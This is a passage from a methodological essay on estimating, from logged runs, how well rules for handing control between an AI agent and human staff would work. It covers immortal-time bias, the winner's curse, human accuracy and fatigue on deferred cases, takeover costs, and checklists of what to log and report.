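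To measure the step effect in the 100-run example, we start the comparison at the moment when staff could first take over. The 40 runs they took over and the 40 they left both succeed 75% of the time. To compare the whole rules "always take over when you can" and "never take over", we add the 20 early failures back to both, because the two rules would have treated those runs identically. Each rule also gets the 40 surviving runs that followed it, which count double to stand in for the other 40. Both rules therefore succeed in 60 runs out of 100.

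Hansford and colleagues describe the general version of this, *clone-censor-weight*. The analyst makes a copy of each run for every rule it is still compatible with, drops a copy when the run departs from that copy's rule, and gives more weight to similar runs that remain. Importance weights achieve the same thing, provided the analyst applies them to every run that started, not just those that reached a decision point.

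None of this is possible if the log only records whether a human was involved at some point in a conversation. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) points out that the bias can affect any outcome, not only death, and that avoiding it often requires splitting the follow-up into short intervals. A switching log therefore needs to record the time of every takeover and every ending.

An analyst can catch the error by testing on runs in which only the machine acted. The analyst draws a random step for each run, labels the run "taken over" if it lasts that long, and then carries out the full analysis. Any benefit that appears is false, because there were no takeovers.

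Runs that end early in success cause the opposite error. If the first 20 runs had succeeded before anyone could step in, the machine's row would show 50 successes in 60 runs, or 83%, and useless takeovers would look harmful. This is plausible at a support desk, where many customers leave happy after one reply.

The same problem arises whenever an analyst groups runs by something known only later. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) shows it for treatment length, since only patients who survive five years can complete five years of a drug. Similarly, a run in which a human kept control for ten steps must have lasted at least ten steps. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* describes participants with measures such as the average position of human actions within a run and the *handback rate*, the share of interventions after which the agent acts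 again. These measures describe habits well, but nobody can calculate them until the run is over. A run that fails while the human is in control counts as one without a handback, so a high handback rate will tend to go with success even if handing back achieves nothing.

Who takes over also matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who waited until the robot was closer to failing. If some robots can no longer be saved by then, a comparison of completed takeovers will omit those failures from the more experienced group's results.

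A related error is to count runs that were already under human control when the log began. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy, which seemed to protect women from heart disease in a study that compared current users with non-users. Women whom the therapy had harmed early on were less likely to be in the study. When other researchers used the same data to compare women who were just starting the therapy with women who weren't, they found a higher risk among those starting it, as a randomised trial had. Similarly, if a log opens at nine, it includes conversations that staff took over at eight only if they haven't already collapsed, so only takeovers that begin after nine should count.

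### Picking the best of twenty rules

Analysts usually evaluate more than one switching rule. Suppose they try 20 that all perform the same as the current one, and each estimated gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest estimate will be about 5.6 points on average. With three rules it would be 2.5, and with 100 it would be 7.5. The rule with the highest estimate is probably highest partly by luck, an effect called the *winner's curse*.

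Estimates from one log are rarely independent, because neighbouring thresholds lead to mostly the same decisions. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.75, the bias in the winner's estimate would be 2.8 points instead of 5.6. The same bias arises when someone analyses a single rule in many ways, such as with different caps on the weights, and keeps the most favourable result.

An ordinary confidence bound is too optimistic for the rule with the highest estimated gain. A one-sided 95% lower bound lies 4.9 points below each estimate. If none of the 20 rules has any real gain and their estimates are independent, the highest estimate's bound will still be above zero 64% of the time. A bound that covers all 20 rules at once has to lie 8.4 points below each estimate, so a highest estimate of 5.6 points gets a lower bound of −2.8.

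Another solution is to choose the rule on one half of the log and estimate its value on the other. The luck that helped the winning rule in the first half doesn't carry over, so its estimate in the second half averages zero, the correct value. The standard deviation rises from 3 points to 4.2 because each half contains fewer runs. All the steps of a run have to go into the same half, and if staff get tired or queues build up, whole shifts should stay together too. If the analyst dislikes the second estimate and goes back for another rule, the winner's curse returns, because the second half has now influenced the choice.

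Held-out evaluation works if we weight the outcomes that occurred using known switching probabilities, but it can fail if we use a model to fill in the outcomes that didn't occur. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no policy could do better than random assignment, yet model-based evaluation still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also found 55 papers from the past decade in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two used model-based evaluation.

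Choosing a policy on one half of the log and evaluating it on the other doesn't remove an error that both halves produce. Suppose staff succeed at 70% of tickets overall but at 50% of those about tax invoices, which they rarely handle. The machine succeeds at 60% of the invoice tickets. Staff handled ten invoice tickets in each half of the log. Most flexible models pull uncertain estimates toward the average, so one might act as if it had added 40 average tickets to those ten and predict a staff success rate of (10 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.7)/50 = 66%. The model fitted to the first half would lead us to defer invoice tickets, and the model fitted to the second half would estimate a gain of 6 percentage points, but deferring them would lower their success rate by 10 points.

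Real policies evaluated this way may still be good. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind two refugee-matching systems before publishing it. One of those groups has since shown gains for its system by weighting observed results.

When we compare only a few finished rules, the best correction depends on what we want to know. Suppose two rules have true gains of 2 and 3 points but estimates of 6 and 4, so we pick the first. The estimate is 4 points above that rule's true gain and 3 above the best available one, and we lose 1 point by picking the wrong rule. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, prove that the difference between the first two numbers always equals the third, and find that no method is best for all three. Uncorrected estimates from all the data did best in their simulations for choosing which option to adopt. To predict how the chosen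 option would perform, they recommend *cross-fitting* unless the options differ a lot. Cross-fitting repeatedly selects an option on one part of the data and evaluates it on another. Corrections also add variance, sometimes so much that we can no longer tell whether the winner beats the current rule.

We can also choose a rule partly by how likely it is to show a significant gain in the later test, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes. Suppose one rule has a true gain of 4 points and a standard error of 3, and another, closer to the logged rule, has a true gain of 3 points and a standard error of 1. In a one-sided 5% test, the first will show a significant gain about 38% of the time and the second about 91%. An organisation that wants to be sure of an improvement might prefer the second.

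A rule fixed before anyone sees the results has no winner's curse. One example is a threshold set so that staff get a tenth of the cases, because it depends only on the scores. Even in medicine, where researchers routinely register trials in advance, only 35% of studies that use observational data to imitate a trial are registered, according to *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*.

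The winner's curse inflates the estimate for whichever rule scores best, whether that rule defers more or less. If a company that sends many cases to staff looks for savings by picking the best-scoring of 20 rules that send fewer, it will tend to overstate how well the machine performs without staff.

### People who do worse than expected

Many of these studies use software in place of a human. In the tests described earlier, handovers went to a planner, a stronger language model or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The method of Joshi and colleagues assumes that a clinician who takes over will treat the patient exactly as clinicians did in the log, and that every handover has the same cost.

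Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how people handle the cases a machine defers to them. The task was to say whether a photo from an automatic wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on a balanced set of images. The researchers showed 198 people 80 images that the machine had deferred, chosen so that the machine would have been right on half of them. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the machine, and 61.9% when a message said it had deferred.

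Anyone who assumed 96% accuracy on these images would have predicted that deferral would gain 46 points, but the best version gained 12. The difficulty of the images probably explains most of the difference, although the participants may also have had less practice than the volunteers.

Small changes to the screen also affected accuracy. Across all conditions, showing the machine's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On images that the machine got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. A log from a system that hid the machine's prediction may therefore be a poor guide to how accurate people would be with a system that shows it.

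The mix of deferred cases also affects people's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images that a machine had deferred. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies and was right 75% of the time. In the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one kind, and accuracy was 65% and 66%. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. The researchers suspect that after a long run of identical answers, participants began to doubt themselves and switched answers when they shouldn't have, though this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis.

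The people in the lopsided groups had become worse at only some images. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies were right on 62% of the smooth ones and 86% of the others. Weighting the two kinds equally gives 74%, almost the same as the balanced group. But the rule mostly sent them smooth galaxies, so their actual accuracy was 65%. Applying the balanced group's accuracy on each kind of image to this mix would predict 73%. Adjusting for the type of case is therefore not enough when the mix itself changes how people answer.

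Deferral rules do send people a lopsided mix of cases. In a chest X-ray task, only about 3% of the training images showed the condition. Three standard methods that deferred 10% of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with the condition. If the logged rule produced a lopsided mix and the new rule produces a more balanced one, the error reverses and people will do better than estimated from the log.

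Ignoring the time a person needs to take over makes deferral look better than it is. Many logged takeovers start because the person has noticed a problem and so already understands the situation, but a person called in by a switching rule may not. A distracted driver might need five seconds to look up and understand the road, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. If the evaluation starts human control at the moment of the request, it credits the driver with acting 140 metres too early. The log should record both the request and the first human action, and the evaluation should treat the machine as in control until that action.

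When takeovers are rare, the person has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. Pesenti and colleagues cite research on visual search, including simulated airport screening and real mammograms, in which people were more likely to miss targets when they were rare. Their own participants showed the opposite pattern, but they had to classify every image rather than watch for an occasional problem.

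People can also notice less when they supervise an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites and tended to follow its path instead of looking at the whole page. After the agent picked a product, one said, "I did not even see other ones." Someone who takes over after watching this way knows less than a person who did the task alone, so records of people working alone will overstate how well takeovers go.

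**Skill.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people are already becoming less able to oversee agents. It disputes the objection that they will adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise its actions. Its evidence includes people's reports of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity while people used a language model. Neither measures how well someone takes over after months of hardly doing the task. An organisation could measure that by giving staff occasional test cases with known answers and comparing those who take over daily with those who take over monthly.

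Being part of a team can also improve people's work. Telling Bondi's participants that the machine had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, possibly because they concentrated harder. If staff in the log didn't know which cases were difficult for the machine and the new system shows them, estimates from the log may understate the value of deferral. The safest check is to run the new rule for whole shifts, with the real screen and staff, and compare their success on each kind of case with the forecast.

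### When one takeover affects the next

The assumption that runs don't interfere is reasonable for the stored image labels that Palomba and colleagues used, but not when the same few people serve many runs. At a busy desk, a person who takes over for one customer keeps another waiting.

Waiting times rise steeply before a desk reaches its limit. The two staff at the earlier desk can together handle twelve takeovers an hour. If customers arrive at random and handling times vary as standard queueing models assume, the average wait is 8 minutes at eight takeovers an hour, 23 minutes at ten and 53 minutes at eleven. A log recorded at eight takeovers an hour contains few customers who waited an hour, so reweighting it can't show how many customers would give up during waits that long.

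More takeovers can also wear people out. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also identified nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. Because these people were selected for their falls in accuracy, some of the falls may have been chance. People also tire at different rates, and accuracy in Pesenti and colleagues' study was flat across all 150 images.

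Suppose a staff member succeeds at 80% of first takeovers in a shift, and the success rate falls by one percentage point with each further takeover. The logged rule defers 10 of the 30 tangled points in each shift, so the average human success rate in the log is 75.5%. The machine succeeds at 65% of tangled points.

| | Forecast from the log | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Human success rate with 30 takeovers | 75.5% | 65.5% |
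| Successes gained per shift by deferring 20 more points | 2.1 | −0.9 |

The extra takeovers lower the number of successes, even though staff beat the machine by more than 10 points in the log. An analyst could find the problem by plotting staff success on similar cases against the number of takeovers so far in the shift. The problem would be harder to find if the hardest cases always arrived late in the day.

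Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for fatigue by including the number of cases a person has already handled in the deferral rule's state. They criticise most earlier methods for treating experts as "static oracles". In one example, a person starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95% and then declines toward 50%. Their method did better than rules that ignore fatigue, but the accuracy curves were simulated and the simulated people don't recover within a session, so the results don't show how quickly real staff tire.

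The warm-up phase is one reason deferring less can also give worse results than expected, since someone who gets one takeover a week may never reach the 95%. In the simple example above, the error goes the other way. If the logged rule deferred all 30 points and a new rule would defer ten, the human success rate in the log would be 65.5%, which understates the 75.5% that fresher staff would achieve.

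### Costs that the score leaves out

In the first support log, having staff handle every point instead of only the tangled ones added 16 successes and 800 takeovers. Having staff handle every point is therefore the best rule if we count only successes, but not if we subtract more than 16/800 = 0.02 successes for each takeover.

If a takeover takes four minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, each takeover costs $2. All-human control then pays only if a resolved complaint is worth more than $100. Deferring only at tangled points adds 40 successes for 200 takeovers compared with never deferring, so it pays if a resolved complaint is worth more than $10. For most shops, a resolved complaint will be worth between $10 and $100, so ignoring the cost of takeovers would lead them to choose the wrong rule.

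Someone may also have to watch for when a human should take over. A supervisor who spends one minute on each of the 1,000 points to find the 200 tangled ones needs nearly 17 hours, more than the 13 hours of takeovers that result. The cost formula from *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* has no term for a person watching while the machine is in control.

Counting takeovers can be misleading if they vary in length, because a rule with fewer takeovers may still use more human time. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared control for navigating city streets, first treated takeovers in its simulated tests as instantaneous, which in practice meant 0.2 seconds of human control. It then recalculated the results for takeovers of one, two or three seconds. There were fewer takeovers, because a long one covers moments when others would have started, but the human was in control for a larger share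 of the time.

Errors in estimating human time can also make deferral, or having a human do everything, look worse than it is. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would need at most about 3 hours of human time a month, compared with 302 hours for people to check all 109,000 images. The 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds per image, but they put easy images at about one second. At that speed, people could check everything in about 33 hours. The system would still save a lot of work, but only about a tenth as much as estimated.

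A yes-or-no score can also undervalue deferral. If the 800 extra takeovers also prevented one mistaken payment as harmful as 50 failed complaints, all-human control would be worthwhile as long as the burden of each takeover was worth no more than 66/800 = 0.08 successes, four times the earlier limit. Such payments are so rare that a log of 1,000 points may contain none, so an evaluator has to estimate this part of the value from incident records or make an explicit assumption about it.

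### Hard cases and late takeovers

Deferral most often looks worse than it is because people get the harder cases, as staff did in the first support log. Bondi's machine was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. On a selection of the deferred images, people were right 61.9% of the time, and the machine would have been right half the time. People look much worse than the machine only if their 61.9% is compared with its 97.8% on the images it kept.

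Late takeovers cause a similar problem in longer runs. If staff step in only after a conversation has gone badly wrong, the log records only how well they handle nearly lost cases. A low success rate there doesn't show that early takeovers would fail, and if the log contains no early takeovers, weighting can't estimate how often they would succeed.

These errors don't reliably cancel. A log can contain hard cases that make staff look worse than they are and early machine failures that make staff look better than they are. The two biases may nearly cancel by chance, and correcting only the inconvenient one can then make the estimate less accurate.

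### What to record and what to report

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends writing down, before fitting any model, the randomised trial one would have liked to run, including who could enter it, when follow-up starts and which rules it compares. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* presents a 21-item checklist for medical studies that imitate a trial in this way. That checklist is for treatments assigned once, at the start, so an evaluation of repeated switching needs additions. The log should hold the following:

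| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every run that started, with the time and reason it ended | Early endings belong to every rule they are compatible with |
| Each point at which control could have passed, including those where it didn't | Gives the takeovers a fair comparison group |
| What the controller and the switching software could see | Allows like-for-like comparisons |
| The machine's proposed action, recorded before the switch | Shows where the two agents would have differed |
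| The probability of each controller, the one drawn and the one who acted | Makes weighting possible and reveals handovers that nobody answered |
| Times of the request, the first human action and the return of control | Measures delay and the length of takeovers |
| Which person took over, and how many takeovers they had already had that shift | Reveals differences in skill and signs of fatigue |
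| What the screen told them about the machine | People's accuracy depends on it |
| Their reason for stepping in, recorded before the result is known | Helps to find facts missing from the log |
| Final result, severity of any failure, staff minutes and customer waiting time | Allows the net value to be calculated |
| Versions of the machine and the switching rule | Stops an analyst from pooling different systems by accident |

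The names of staff needn't leave the organisation, since a stable code for each person is enough for the analysis.

A report based on such a log should give readers enough to spot each error for themselves.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Number of rules and analyses tried, and when the final rule was fixed | The winner's estimate comes from the data used to choose it |
| Runs that ended before the first possible takeover, by result | They appear under only one controller |
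| Result of the test with fake takeovers | A benefit where there can't be one |
| Effective sample size and largest weights | A few runs determine the estimate |
| Estimates from weighting, from a model and from both combined | They disagree by more than their errors allow |
| How strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result | Something already recorded is that strong |
| Takeovers per person per hour, in the log and under the new rule | The new rate lies outside the range in the log |
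| Who or what played the human | A planner, a model or people who never faced deferred cases |
| Gain before costs, number of extra takeovers and break-even cost per takeover | Only the first is given |
| Forecast and observed results from a trial of the new rule | Nobody made the comparison |

The forecast in the last row should be recorded before the trial starts. If the forecast for a new rule is a 4-point rise in success with 150 takeovers a week, and the trial shows a 1-point rise with 220, the report should give both pairs of numbers. The 70 extra takeovers would suggest looking first at how the new rule changed the cases that reach staff, and the 3-point shortfall would suggest looking first at how staff handled those cases.
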